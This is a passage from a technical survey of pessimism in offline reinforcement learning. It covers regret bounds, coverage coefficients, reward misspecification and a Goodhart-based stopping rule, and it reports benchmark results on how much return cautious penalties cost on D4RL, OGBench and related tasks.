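In the example, a margin of 1.2, or four standard deviations, has a 94% chance of being large enough for all thousand uncovered policies at once. If the margin for the covered policy is 0.05, the bound is 1.25 without pessimism, 0.68 at α = 0.5 and 0.10 at α = 1. The actual regret falls faster than the bound, because at α = 0.5 the agent already picks the covered policy about 84% of the time.

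Buckman and colleagues' bound never gets worse as α rises to 1, although they write that the best α generally lies between the extremes. Raising α increases the bound's first term in proportion to m(π) and reduces the second in proportion to the largest margin, which is at least as large as m(π). The argument for a lower α is that a margin wide enough for every policy at once is far wider than a typical error.

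The same analysis covers methods that penalize a policy for departing from the behaviour policy. Buckman and colleagues show that replacing the margin's uncertainty about each action with its largest possible value, regardless of what the log contains, yields such a penalty. The penalty then doesn't shrink as the log grows, so even unlimited data doesn't guarantee the best policy. Once α reaches 1 − γ, which is 0.01 if γ is 0.99, the agent copies the log. Removing the overestimation term from the bound requires α = 1, which is far above that value.

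### When the proxy is the wrong reward

The inequality does not require the proxy's errors to come from scarce data. The true worth f can be the return under the reward the designer actually wants, and f̂ can be the perfectly measured return under the reward as written.

Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section has unlimited data. The written reward gives routes A, B and C averages of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, but C's true value is −5 because of seedlings in the soil. The overestimate of C is 5.8, and the first term is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Adding the two gives a bound of 5.5, which is also what the robot loses by taking C instead of A. A margin based on the number of trips doesn't reduce this loss. To remove the overestimation term, the robot would need scores that don't exceed the true return even when the written reward is wrong.

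### Competing with the policies in the data

The theory of offline reinforcement learning assumes that the recorded reward is correct and is about how much data the agent needs. That amount depends on C*, the coverage ratio C_π of the best policy, which Rashidinejad and colleagues call the *single-policy concentrability coefficient*. It equals 1 if the log came from the best policy. For a single choice, it is 1 divided by the best action's share of the log, so it is 10 if the best action makes up a tenth of the entries.

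For a single choice, the guarantee for the lower confidence bound assumes that every action a has a margin b(a) at least as large as the error in its average reward. The chosen action is then truly worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best action's lower bound because the agent picked the highest. The best action's lower bound is at most twice its margin below its true worth. The regret is therefore at most twice the best action's margin, however poorly the log covers the other actions. If the delivery robot's reward is correct and route A is the best, A's margin of 0.08 limits the regret to 0.16. If route B is the best, the limit is 1.54, which is more than the whole range of the reward and so guarantees nothing.

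Jin and colleagues prove a similar result for a task of H steps. With high probability, the regret of pessimistic value iteration is at most

2 × (average of Γ₁(s₁, a₁) + … + Γ_H(s_H, a_H) when the best policy chooses the actions)

Penalties on states and actions that the best policy never visits don't appear in this sum. Jin and colleagues call this an *oracle property*, because the agent does about as well as if somebody had told it which parts of the log matter. If a fixed share of the K recorded runs covers the best policy's path, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

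Another theorem shows that when rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, for any algorithm there is a problem and a log on which its regret is at least a constant times the sum of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) along the best policy's path. The pessimistic agent's regret is at most 2β times the same sum, and β grows in proportion to d × H, where H is the number of steps. With ten features and twenty steps, the upper bound is at least 200 times the lower bound, up to a constant factor. Pessimism is therefore "optimal" only in how fast its regret falls as data accumulate, and its regret on a given log could still be far from the best possible.

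Rashidinejad and colleagues state the rates in terms of C*. In the table below, N is the number of logged entries and S is the number of states. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Guarantee for pessimism | Limit for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice, C* of 2 or more | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
| Choice that depends on the situation | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N |
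| Many steps | √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) |

In the second row, the quality of the log makes a large difference. With ten situations and 10,000 entries, the formula gives 0.001 when C* is 1, 0.033 when C* is 2 and 0.096 when C* is 10. Regret falls in proportion to 1/N on a log of expert behaviour, the same rate as imitation, and in proportion to 1/√N on other logs. The same algorithm achieves both rates without knowing C*.

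The third row shows how quickly the required data grow when decisions have long consequences. With ten states, a C* of 2 and a γ of 0.99, returns can reach 100. To bring the regret down to 1 point, the guarantee requires 200 billion entries, while the lower limit for any algorithm is 10 million. Rashidinejad and colleagues attribute part of this gap to their choice of penalty, and expect that a penalty based on the variance of outcomes would remove it.

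All these guarantees compare the agent only with policies that the data cover. Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that their results hold for any comparison policy, with its own C_π in place of C*. The agent therefore does nearly as well as every well-covered policy, but if C* is infinite it has no guarantee against the best one. For example, the can-collecting robot's log contains no low-battery searches. Even if searching at low battery is better, the robot could always recharge instead, and the theorems would still hold.

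### When copying beats caution

Pure copying is provably better than the lower confidence bound in one case. If C* is below 2 in a single choice, the best action is expected to make up more than half of the log. An agent that ignores the rewards and picks the most common action is then wrong only if another action happens to appear at least as often. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that this agent's regret falls exponentially with the size of the log. If C* is 1.5, the regret is at most 0.003 with 100 entries and far below a billionth with 400. For the pessimistic agent, the formula √(C*/N) gives 0.12 and 0.06.

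A large enough penalty produces the same choice, but Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty setting gets the best rate both when C* is 1.5 and when it is 6. To choose the best one, a designer would have to know in advance how good the log is.

The advantage of copying also disappears once there is more than one situation. Suppose a log has 3,000 entries covering two situations. The first, which comes up in 49% of the agent's decisions, has 980 correct actions and 1,000 wrong ones in the log. The second has 1,020 correct actions and no wrong ones. C* is still 1.5, but the most common action in the first situation is the wrong one. If a correct action is worth 1 point and a wrong one nothing, the copying agent loses 0.49 points per decision on average, and a larger log with the same proportions doesn't help. The pessimistic agent has about a thousand trials of each action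 in the first situation, enough to tell them apart.

### Is pessimism really optimal?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dispute the claim that theory singles out pessimism. They study a single choice among k actions, with nᵢ logged trials of action i, and compare rules that pick the action with the highest value of

(average logged reward) + α/√nᵢ

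In this formula, a negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it neutral, and a positive α makes it optimistic, so it favours actions that are rare in the log. Optimism seems pointless for an agent that chooses once from a fixed log and cannot explore.

Yet all these rules have nearly the same worst case. Let n_min be the number of trials of the least-tried action. Xiao and colleagues prove that every rule has regret of at least a constant times 1/√n_min on some problem, and that any α within the usual confidence margins, positive or negative, keeps the regret below 12√(log(k/δ)/n_min) on every problem. These bounds differ only by a constant and a logarithmic factor, so optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules are all *minimax optimal* up to logarithms.

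Suppose a log has 1,000 trials of one action and 4 of another. An optimistic algorithm loses if the rare action is worse than the common one, and a pessimistic algorithm loses if it is better. An estimate from four trials can be too high or too low by about the same amount, and a worst case over all problems includes both errors.

This doesn't contradict the rates in terms of C*. Rashidinejad and colleagues take the worst case only over problems with a given C*, which excludes those where the log rarely includes the best action, while Xiao and colleagues take it over all problems with the given counts. Pessimism has an advantage because of the assumption that the log covers a good policy, and someone who rejects that assumption has no minimax reason to prefer pessimism.

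Two rules with the same worst case can still differ on most problems. Some algorithms that learn by exploring do nearly as well on every problem as any reasonable algorithm could. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule for a fixed log has this property. Their proof uses two mirror-image problems, one where the first action is better and one where the second is. A rule biased towards the first action does extremely well on the first problem, and its worst case remains acceptable. A rule with the opposite bias does equally well on the second problem. No single rule can match both, and the shortfall grows exponentially with √n_min. With the constant in the theorem set to 1, any rule has some problem on which its regret is at least 15 times that of the rule biased towards the better action when n_min is 100, and at least 188 times when n_min is 400.

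These factors can be large even when both rules have tiny regret. When the log has 100 trials of each action, the two actions in the proof differ by one point of average reward, and the noise in a single trial has a standard deviation of one point. The neutral rule would then pick the wrong action in fewer than one in a trillion logs, and the ratio is large because the specialized rule's regret is even smaller. The theorem rules out a formal kind of optimality, but it is weak evidence that the choice between sensible rules matters when every action has plenty of data.

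The choice does matter when the log covers some actions well and others hardly at all. According to upper bounds that Xiao and colleagues derive for each rule, the pessimistic rule does well if some good action has many trials. The optimistic rule does well if every action worse than some good action has many trials. The neutral rule needs both conditions. If the log contains only bad actions, the pessimistic rule picks one of them, while the optimistic rule picks an untried action, which in this case is better.

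How often does each situation arise? Xiao and colleagues suppose that m of the k actions, chosen at random, have unlimited data and that the rest have one trial each. The pessimist's bound is then better than the optimist's with a probability of at least

1 − m!(k − m)!/k!

With ten actions, five of them well sampled, the pessimist's bound is better with probability 99.6%. It is no better only if the five well-sampled actions are the five worst, which is one of the 252 ways to choose five. With two actions, one of them well sampled, the probability is at least a half.

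This compares upper bounds, and a rule with a higher bound may still have lower regret, but simulations showed the same pattern for regret itself. With two actions, the optimist and the pessimist each did best on half of the problems. As the number of actions grew, the share of problems on which the pessimist beat both rivals approached 100%. The optimist still did best on problems designed to suit it, in which only the best of a hundred actions was neglected in the log. Actions in a real log aren't chosen at random either. People usually repeat what has worked, which helps the pessimist, but a log from a badly run system could hurt it.

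Xiao and colleagues then offer a defence of pessimism that doesn't depend on random sampling. They divide the regret on each problem by that problem's difficulty, measured by how accurately one could estimate the best action's value from the log if told which action was best. The pessimistic rule's worst ratio is at most a constant times √(log n), where n is the size of the log. For the optimistic and neutral rules, there are logs on which the ratio exceeds this bound by an arbitrarily large factor.

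The result depends on the weighting, which counts a large regret less heavily when the log contains little information about the best action. Those are the problems on which pessimism fails. A designer who considers such failures excusable has a good reason to be pessimistic, but one who has a log of mediocre behaviour and badly needs something better does not. Xiao and colleagues present the result as a description of when pessimism helps.

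### Never worse than the reference

The basic guarantee for objective pessimism needs no statistics. Let π₀ be the reference policy and 𝓡 the set of candidate rewards. Score each policy π by its worst advantage over the reference:

score(π) = min over r in 𝓡 of [J(π, r) − J(π₀, r)]

The reference policy π₀ scores zero, because its advantage over itself is zero under every reward. The maximin policy π̂ has the highest score, so it scores at least zero, which means its return is at least as high as that of π₀ under every reward in 𝓡. If 𝓡 contains the true reward, π̂ does at least as well as π₀ by the designer's real wishes.

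The subtraction is essential because, without a reference, maximin guarantees only that the return won't fall below the calculated worst case. In the earlier example with two hypotheses, plain maximin picks action B, which is 5 points worse than A if the first hypothesis is true.

The guarantee weakens gradually if its assumptions are slightly wrong. If the agent's estimate of each return can be off by up to e because it doesn't know the dynamics exactly, the chosen policy can be worse than the reference by up to 2e. If the true reward is missing from the set, but one of the candidates differs from it by at most η in any state, the shortfall can reach 2η/(1 − γ), which is 2 points when η is 0.01 and γ is 0.99.

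But an agent can satisfy the guarantee by doing exactly what the reference does. The inequality of Buckman and colleagues shows how much better the agent must do. If the true reward is in 𝓡, a policy's worst advantage never exceeds its true advantage, so the overestimation term is at most zero. What remains is

regret ≤ min over π of ( [J(π*, r*) − J(π, r*)] + [true advantage of π − worst advantage of π] )

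where r* is the true reward and π* the best policy for it. The agent therefore competes with policies on whose advantage the candidates roughly agree, just as coverage pessimism competes with policies that the data cover. For the delivery robot with route A as its reference, the candidates put the advantage of route C at either +0.3 or −5.5. The robot stays on A. If the soil turns out to be bare, it has given up 0.3 on every trip, and the guarantee allows this.

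### Stopping before the proxy misleads

A designer might be willing to say only that the written reward points in roughly the right direction, rather than list candidate rewards. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this assumption to derive a rule for when to stop training. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that training on a proxy reward will first raise the true return and then lower it.

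A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where each weight is the discounted time the policy spends on a state-action pair. We can therefore treat a policy as a point whose coordinates are these weights, and a reward as a direction in the same space. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. To measure how much two rewards differ, we remove any part of each that doesn't affect how policies rank, then take the angle between their directions. An angle of zero means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

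If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, training on the proxy at first raises both returns. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, training can continue only along that face. The path then bends away from the proxy's direction, and the true return may start to fall.

Suppose the designer is confident that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, and that the next training step points at an angle φ from the proxy. The least favourable reward within θ of the proxy is at an angle of φ + θ to the step, so the step can't reduce the true return as long as φ + θ is at most 90°. This is equivalent to

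cos φ ≥ sin θ

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in behaviour, as a fraction of the steepest gain possible. Training should continue while this fraction is at least 34% if θ is 20°, or 71% if θ is 45°, so a less trustworthy reward means stopping earlier. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the gain falls steadily during training, this rule finds the policy with the best worst case of all those along the path.

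No step before the stopping point lowers the true return, so the final policy is at least as good as the initial one. The initial policy therefore serves as the reference policy. In Karwowski and colleagues' algorithm, the initial policy acts at random, so this guarantee is modest. They also show how to find the policy with the best worst case among all policies, not only those on the training path. That version uses no reference policy, so the derivation above doesn't apply to it.

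Tests of the stopping rule used small problems, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 cells and random environments with up to 512 states. In 30,400 runs with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards, training to the end lowered the true return from its peak 19.3% of the time, while training with the stopping rule never did. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. In four-fifths of the runs, the true return would not have declined anyway, so stopping early could only lose reward.

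The experiments also used the exact angle, which a designer wouldn't know. If the true angle is larger than the designer's θ, the policy can do as badly as if training had never stopped. If it is smaller, the rule still prevents any decline but stops training sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly when avoiding a decline is essential.

### What each side takes for granted

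Coverage pessimism and objective pessimism have guarantees of the same form, but each assumes that somebody has already solved the other's problem.

| | Coverage pessimism | Objective pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed correct | The recorded rewards | The predicted return of each policy under each reward |
| Must be wide enough | The margin around each estimate | The set of candidate rewards, or the angle θ |
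| Where its width comes from | Counts of logged trials | An account of how designers make mistakes |
| Competes with | Policies the data cover | Policies on whose advantage the candidates agree |
| Effect of a larger log | Smaller margins | None on doubts about the designer's wishes |

Jin and colleagues assume that every recorded reward comes from the same reward function later used to evaluate the agent, which is easy to overlook. A log that accurately records the wrong reward does not meet this condition. They describe their requirement on the data as minimal because the log can come from any mixture of policies, even one that an adversary chose.

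An agent can apply both kinds of caution, but its guarantee then needs both sets of assumptions. Suppose it scores each policy by its lowest estimated return over the candidate rewards, minus a margin that covers the estimation error under all of them. For any comparison policy π, the inequality then limits the agent's regret to the sum of three terms: how far π falls short of the best policy, how far the true return of π lies above its worst case over the candidates, and twice the margin for π. In the delivery robot example, suppose the true return is 0.9 for route B and 0.5 for route A. The robot takes A, so its regret is 0.4. Using A as the comparison policy gives a limit of 0.4 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.56.

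*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results from 2018 to 2025 that guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability. In the survey's general template, the number of samples needed is proportional to a coverage factor such as C* times a measure of the problem's complexity, divided by the square of the accepted regret. For problems with finitely many states, later work has settled the best possible rate, which Rashidinejad and colleagues had left open. Steier adds that when C* is infinite, no method can reliably improve a policy without further assumptions.

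Much less is known when the values come from an approximating function rather than a table. The existing guarantees assume that the designer's chosen class of functions contains the right value function, and according to Steier, what happens otherwise is poorly understood. This kind of misspecification can occur even when the reward is right. It matters because nearly all the methods tested on benchmarks use neural networks. Steier warns that applying bounds for linear problems to features from a deep network can create false confidence. The survey recommends estimating coverage before trying to improve a policy. Where coverage is poor, it recommends using the log only to estimate a range for each policy's return, and delaying deployment until there are more data.

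## How much return overcaution costs on benchmarks

A regret bound limits what a cautious agent can lose, but the loss on an actual task may be much smaller. Researchers measure that loss by training agents on a fixed log and then running them in a simulator. They most often use *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), the source of many of the scores in earlier sections. D4RL was built on simulators because testing a policy in the real world is hard to standardize, and estimating its return from old data wasn't yet reliable enough.

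### How to read a score

Each D4RL task combines a log, typically of a million steps, with a simulator for testing. To make tasks comparable, Fu and colleagues convert each return into a *normalized score*:

score = 100 × (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists returns on HalfCheetah of −280 for the random policy and 12,135 for the expert. An agent with a return of 5,000 therefore has a normalized score of 42.5, and each point of score equals about 124 points of return. An agent that beats the expert scores above 100.

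The "expert" varies by task. For the running and hopping bodies it is a trained agent, for the simplest mazes it is the hand-written controller that produced the log, and for AntMaze it is an estimate of the highest possible score. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, and its score is the percentage of runs that reach the goal, so a score of 60 there is hardly comparable to a score of 60 on HalfCheetah.

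The scores measure lost return but rarely reflect catastrophe. When the Hopper body falls, the run ends and the agent collects no more reward, but it receives no further penalty. A policy that matches the expert in nine runs and falls immediately in the tenth scores about 90, the same as a policy that never falls but always hops a little slowly. Caution therefore raises a D4RL score only by the return it saves, whereas some other benchmarks, such as Safety Gymnasium, count harmful steps separately.

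*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a harder collection of tasks in which an agent must reach a given goal. The score is the average success rate over five goals. The longest task takes about 3,000 steps, compared with 400 in D4RL's AntMaze. Other versions fix one goal and add rewards to the log, so that researchers can test ordinary offline methods. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), for example, uses 50 of these tasks as its standard set.

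OGBench shows how much pure copying can lose when the recorded behaviour had no particular goal. In one task, a robot arm must learn to solve a nine-button puzzle from a log of random button presses. Copying solved it 2% of the time, while a version of implicit Q-learning, itself a cautious method, solved it 95% of the time. In a medium-sized ant maze, copying succeeded 29% of the time and the best method 96%. But copying had the highest average on a soccer task whose log showed walking and dribbling separately, though its 24% was barely ahead of the next method's 21%.

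Optimism also lowers scores in one OGBench maze, where teleporters send the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. Quasimetric reinforcement learning, which assumes that actions have predictable results, succeeded 86% of the time in an ordinary maze of the same size and 4% of the time in this one. Park and colleagues warn that methods with this assumption are biased towards lucky outcomes. A method without this bias should avoid the teleporters, but even in this maze a wrong turn leads only to a failed run.

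### The same agent with and without a penalty

Two published methods usually differ in many ways besides their caution. Buckman and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between four agents: one copied the logged behaviour, one learned from the log without a penalty, one learned with a penalty based on counts, and one learned with a penalty for departing from the logged behaviour.

The first experiments used a grid of 64 cells with four possible moves, where a fifth of all moves went in a random direction. One experiment kept the log at 2,000 steps and varied the policy that produced it from random to optimal. Another varied the length of the log from a single step to 200,000, using a policy that acted randomly half the time and optimally otherwise. The results are averages over 1,000 trials.

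The results matched the theory's predictions. Copying the logged policy did well only when that policy did. The agent without a penalty did badly on logs from a nearly deterministic policy, which leave most moves untried, and better on more random logs. With enough data, both this agent and the one with the count-based penalty approached the best possible return. The agent with the fixed penalty for departing from the logged policy improved on copying but never reached that return, so the lasting loss of return came from the form of the penalty.

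Buckman and colleagues then trained neural networks on logs of 500,000 steps from four MinAtar games, which are simplified Atari games. They had no sound way to compute a neural network's uncertainty, so they penalized the cautious agent only for departing from the logged behavior. This agent matched the play in good logs and improved somewhat on the play in more random ones, whereas the agent without a penalty failed when trained on logs of near-optimal play.

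Freeway was the exception. On logs that mixed good and random play, the agent without a penalty was nearly optimal, while the cautious agent barely improved on copying the log. The way the penalty works may explain this. The cautious agent replaces a logged action only if another action is worth at least α more, and α was 0.25. In Freeway, the player scores a point each time they cross a road. If γ is 0.99, a wasted step delays all later points and so reduces their value by about 1%. A player who scores every 30 steps has a future return of less than 4, so a wasted step loses less than 0.04, well below α. The cautious agent would therefore keep copying such steps, however much evidence the log contained that they were wasteful.

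The Freeway result comes from only three trials per setting, and the researchers had tuned their agents on a different game, Breakout. A smaller α might have removed the problem. The result is therefore evidence about how much return an agent loses when the penalty is badly set, and a designer who cannot test different settings is likely to set it badly.

### Turning the penalty up

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, tested a range of penalties on a single method. Their method, NEUBAY, trains a policy in simulated runs and normally subtracts nothing for uncertainty. For this test, they subtracted the following amount from the reward at each simulated step:

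λ × (disagreement among the learned models) / (average disagreement over the log)

With λ at 1, a step as uncertain as the average logged step loses one point. The HalfCheetah expert earns about 12 points per step, so a λ of 5 is a heavy penalty even there. The table gives average scores. The NeoRL benchmark uses the same simulated bodies as D4RL but has narrower logs, and Adroit is a set of tasks for a robotic hand. The last two rows leave out tasks that scored about zero.

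| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL running and hopping (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On D4RL's locomotion tasks, a small penalty barely lowered the score, and the largest lowered it by 23 points. In AntMaze, even the smallest penalty ruined performance. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the AntMaze data. The size of the rewards may also have contributed. D4RL's AntMaze gives one point for reaching the goal and nothing before that. If the agent trains on this reward, a penalty of 0.04 per step cancels the whole point in 25 steps, and reaching the goal can take hundreds. An agent that stays in the best-known part of the maze may then earn more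 penalized reward than one that heads for the goal.

The penalty's effect varied widely between datasets. The right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on the medium Hopper data, from 24.5 to 48.2 on the random Hopper data, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on recordings of people twirling a pen with the robotic hand. Each of the three needed a different λ. Heavy penalties significantly reduced the score on six of eight low-quality datasets and made little difference on the medium-expert ones. Too little caution lowered the score by 52 points on the medium Hopper data, more than twice the average loss from the heaviest penalty across all twelve datasets.

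The comparison also favours the agent without a penalty. Ni and colleagues chose the other settings, including a learning rate and the share of real data in training, with λ at zero, then kept them fixed while varying λ. Moderate penalties might reduce return less than the table suggests if all the settings, including λ, were tuned together.

### The trials that tuning needs

The obvious way to find the best penalty for a dataset is to train a policy at each setting, test them all in the real environment, and keep the best. Buckman and colleagues point out that this breaks the rules of offline learning. A penalty that shrinks automatically as the dataset grows would avoid these tests, but they argue that the right rate has to come from a measure of uncertainty, which neural networks lack.

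Ni and colleagues trained six policies for each dataset and tested each one in 20 runs, so testing five values of λ in the same way takes 600 runs per dataset. On a real walking robot, many of those runs would end in the kind of fall that the penalty was supposed to prevent. If the designer skips the trials, the agent acts with a penalty that may be far too high or far too low.

Tuning on test runs also makes published scores higher than a designer could expect in practice. To avoid this, Fu and colleagues divided the D4RL tasks into some for tuning and others for the final measurement. Many later researchers have instead tuned separately for each dataset. Ni and colleagues tune two settings of NEUBAY this way and describe the practice as common among the cautious methods they compare it with. The scores for both NEUBAY and those methods therefore include the benefit of trials that a hospital,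 for example, could not run.

Even choosing when to stop training can need trials. In Buckman and colleagues' experiments, performance varied greatly from one update to the next, and agents often did well early and then collapsed. They recommend fixing the length of training in advance, because otherwise a researcher can unintentionally choose to stop when the agent happens to be doing well.

### Averaging over models instead of fearing the worst

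A penalty treats an untried action as bad, even though the log contains no evidence that it is. NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian") instead averages over the possibilities. Ni and colleagues train 100 models on the log. Their predictions agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere. Each simulated run uses one of these models throughout, and the agent has to work out which kind of world it is in. Because the agent has a memory, it can learn to try an uncertain action, observe the result, and adjust its behavior.

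A choice between two actions, repeated 100 times, illustrates the advantage of trying an unfamiliar action. Action A gives a reward of one point half the time, and the log contains only A. An agent with a large penalty for uncertainty always takes A and collects about 50 points. If B's chance of a reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that tries B ten times and then settles on whichever action looks better collects about 60 points on average. Compared with always taking A, this second agent loses 5 points if B almost never gives a reward and gains 49 if B almost always does.

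This argument assumes that mistakes do little harm. Suppose the first attempt at B may break the robot and end the run with no points. Trying B is still better on average if the probability of a break is below 17%. If breaking the robot also loses 1,000 points, the probability must be below 1%. The agent also needs time to use what it learns. If the run has only ten steps, using all ten to try B gains nothing on average.

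Without a penalty, an agent needs another protection against overestimated values, and NEUBAY uses long simulated runs. Discounting shrinks any error in the value estimate at the end of a run as it carries back to the start. With γ at 0.99, nearly all of the error remains over a few steps, but only 53% remains over 64 steps and 0.6% over 512. In a long run, most of the estimate therefore comes from simulated rewards, which are less prone to overestimation as long as the model is accurate. A run continues until the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log, and many runs last for hundreds of steps.

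Ni and colleagues tried a rule that seemed safer, ending each run as soon as the disagreement exceeded its 90th percentile on the logged steps. The average D4RL score for the running and hopping bodies fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Runs became shorter, and value estimates grew far too high, much as in the edge-of-reach failure. So limiting how far the agent trusts its model can increase the errors that caution is meant to prevent.

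NEUBAY also keeps some caution. It does not simulate beyond the cutoff, and it trains on a large share of real data, which Ni and colleagues compare to a softened penalty. It drops the rule that uncertain actions must be valued below their expected return.

The next table compares its average scores with those of the best cautious rival on each benchmark. For Adroit and AntMaze, the rival is the best one that also learns a model.

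| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best cautious rival |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping (12) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running and hopping (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY scores below the best rival on all four benchmarks. On the D4RL locomotion tasks, it does better than some well-known methods, including MOPO, which averages 70.3, and conservative Q-learning, which averages 61.6. It also set the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, though only three of these improvements were statistically significant. The results show that an agent can stay competitive on many tasks without a penalty, but not that penalties are a mistake.

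Whether averaging over 100 models beats caution depends on the dataset. Ni and colleagues count it among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage. On narrow medium-quality datasets, it was among the best on only 3 of 15 and fell short on 10. On the medium Hopper dataset it scored 54.2, while the best cautious method scored 110.8. A narrow dataset covers only a small part of a complicated environment, so all 100 models can be wrong about the rest, and averaging over them doesn't help.

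Memory mattered less on the D4RL locomotion tasks and NeoRL than the two-action example suggests. Removing it lowered the average score on the locomotion tasks only from 80.1 to 75.8 and slightly raised the average on NeoRL. In AntMaze, however, removing memory lowered the average from 43.2 to 1.3. The agent there is uncertain about the maze's layout, and it can resolve that uncertainty only by remembering where it has been.

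### Uneven penalties

A very large penalty can leave return unchanged. Buckman and colleagues note that subtracting the same constant from every policy's estimated value does not change the choice between policies. The penalty affects behaviour only through its differences between options. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) develops this idea for agents that must act in situations they never saw in training.

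One example is a robot arm with a shoulder and an elbow, whose hand must reach the centre of a circle. The shoulder can be anywhere on the circle, but the training data contain only four positions, a quarter turn apart. The task is the same in every position except for the rotation, so a good agent should treat all positions alike. But if the data cover one position well and another badly, a coverage penalty gives them different values, and a network trained on those values learns that the position matters.

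Weltevrede and colleagues study very wide neural networks that learn to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values. They prove that if those values have the same symmetry as the training positions, and the best action's value exceeds the others by a large enough margin, the agent will very probably act optimally in new positions, however far the values are below the true ones. They also prove that on some tasks, slightly pessimistic values without the symmetry lead to worse behaviour in new positions than far more pessimistic values with it.

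In simulations of the arm with ordinary-sized networks, agents trained on symmetric values stayed close to optimal even when the pessimism was ten times the highest possible return. Agents trained on asymmetric values never did better, and they got worse as the pessimism grew. The amount of pessimism therefore matters when the log is uneven, because a larger penalty increases the unevenness.

The theorems also assume that the pessimistic values already lead to the best action in every training position. This excludes the usual harm from overcaution, which is rejecting a better action that is rare in the log. In the λ sweep, the penalties grew with uncertainty, so they could change which action looked best. The symmetry result is not a reason to use a larger penalty in those cases.

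When the designer knows a symmetry of the task, one remedy is to train the final policy to choose matching actions in rotated copies of the same situation. In tests with implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, Weltevrede and colleagues found that this improved behaviour in new positions more than adding rotated copies to the logged data. The designer has to be right about the symmetry, however. A robot trained to treat two corridors as equivalent will act the same way in both, even if one ends at a staircase it could fall down.

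### When the agent can go on learning

D4RL and OGBench test an agent at the end of offline training. If the agent can keep learning after that, caution has a further drawback that their scores don't measure. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an action with a probability near zero after offline training may be hard to recover later, even if a few trials would have shown it to be good. Later training often strengthens what a policy already does, so a policy that starts narrow can become even narrower.

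They propose that offline training should produce a policy that is good at improving. Such a policy needs to remember what has happened since it began to act, sometimes try uncertain actions, and correct itself when they fail. To measure this, they would add up the return over several successive runs in each of many environments, including some that differ from the one that produced the logged data. An agent that loses return by exploring in its first run could then make up for it in later runs, which a test based on single runs may not allow.

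Ni and colleagues argue for a different goal, using earlier experiments rather than new ones. They accept that some conservatism may still be necessary, and that it fits well with safety when the stakes are high. Their proposed measure has the same gap as D4RL's, because a catastrophe in the first run would appear only as lower return. A cautious fixed policy is also still the sensible choice if nobody will observe the results of its actions, or if it acts only once.

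*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests how the best degree of caution changes when learning continues. Its method, HiP3, uses one log to train a set of policies that range from optimistic to pessimistic. The most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same after offline training, but the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and the reward changed. The same reversal occurred in four settings with different tasks and logs.

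HiP3 therefore keeps several policies and chooses among them at each step while it continues to train. The table compares it with Cal-QL, a variant of conservative Q-learning designed for later fine-tuning. Scores are averaged over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d after 100,000 further steps in the environment. For the changed tasks, the researchers altered gravity, friction, noise and the reward.

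| Log | HiP3, same task | Cal-QL, same task | HiP3, changed task | Cal-QL, changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.7 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 7.4 |
| Medium | 91.1 | 72.0 | 74.6 | 44.2 |
| Mixed | 95.7 | 76.1 | 82.3 | 48.3 |
| Medium-expert | 92.9 | 104.8 | 82.8 | 77.2 |

Cal-QL beat HiP3 only when the log contained expert behaviour and the task didn't change. Caution doesn't explain all of its weakness elsewhere, since HiP3, unlike Cal-QL, also learns a model of the environment. But an agent that learned a model from scratch, without a log, also did better than Cal-QL on average, scoring 71.9 against 65.7 when the task stayed the same and 59.4 against 44.3 when it changed.

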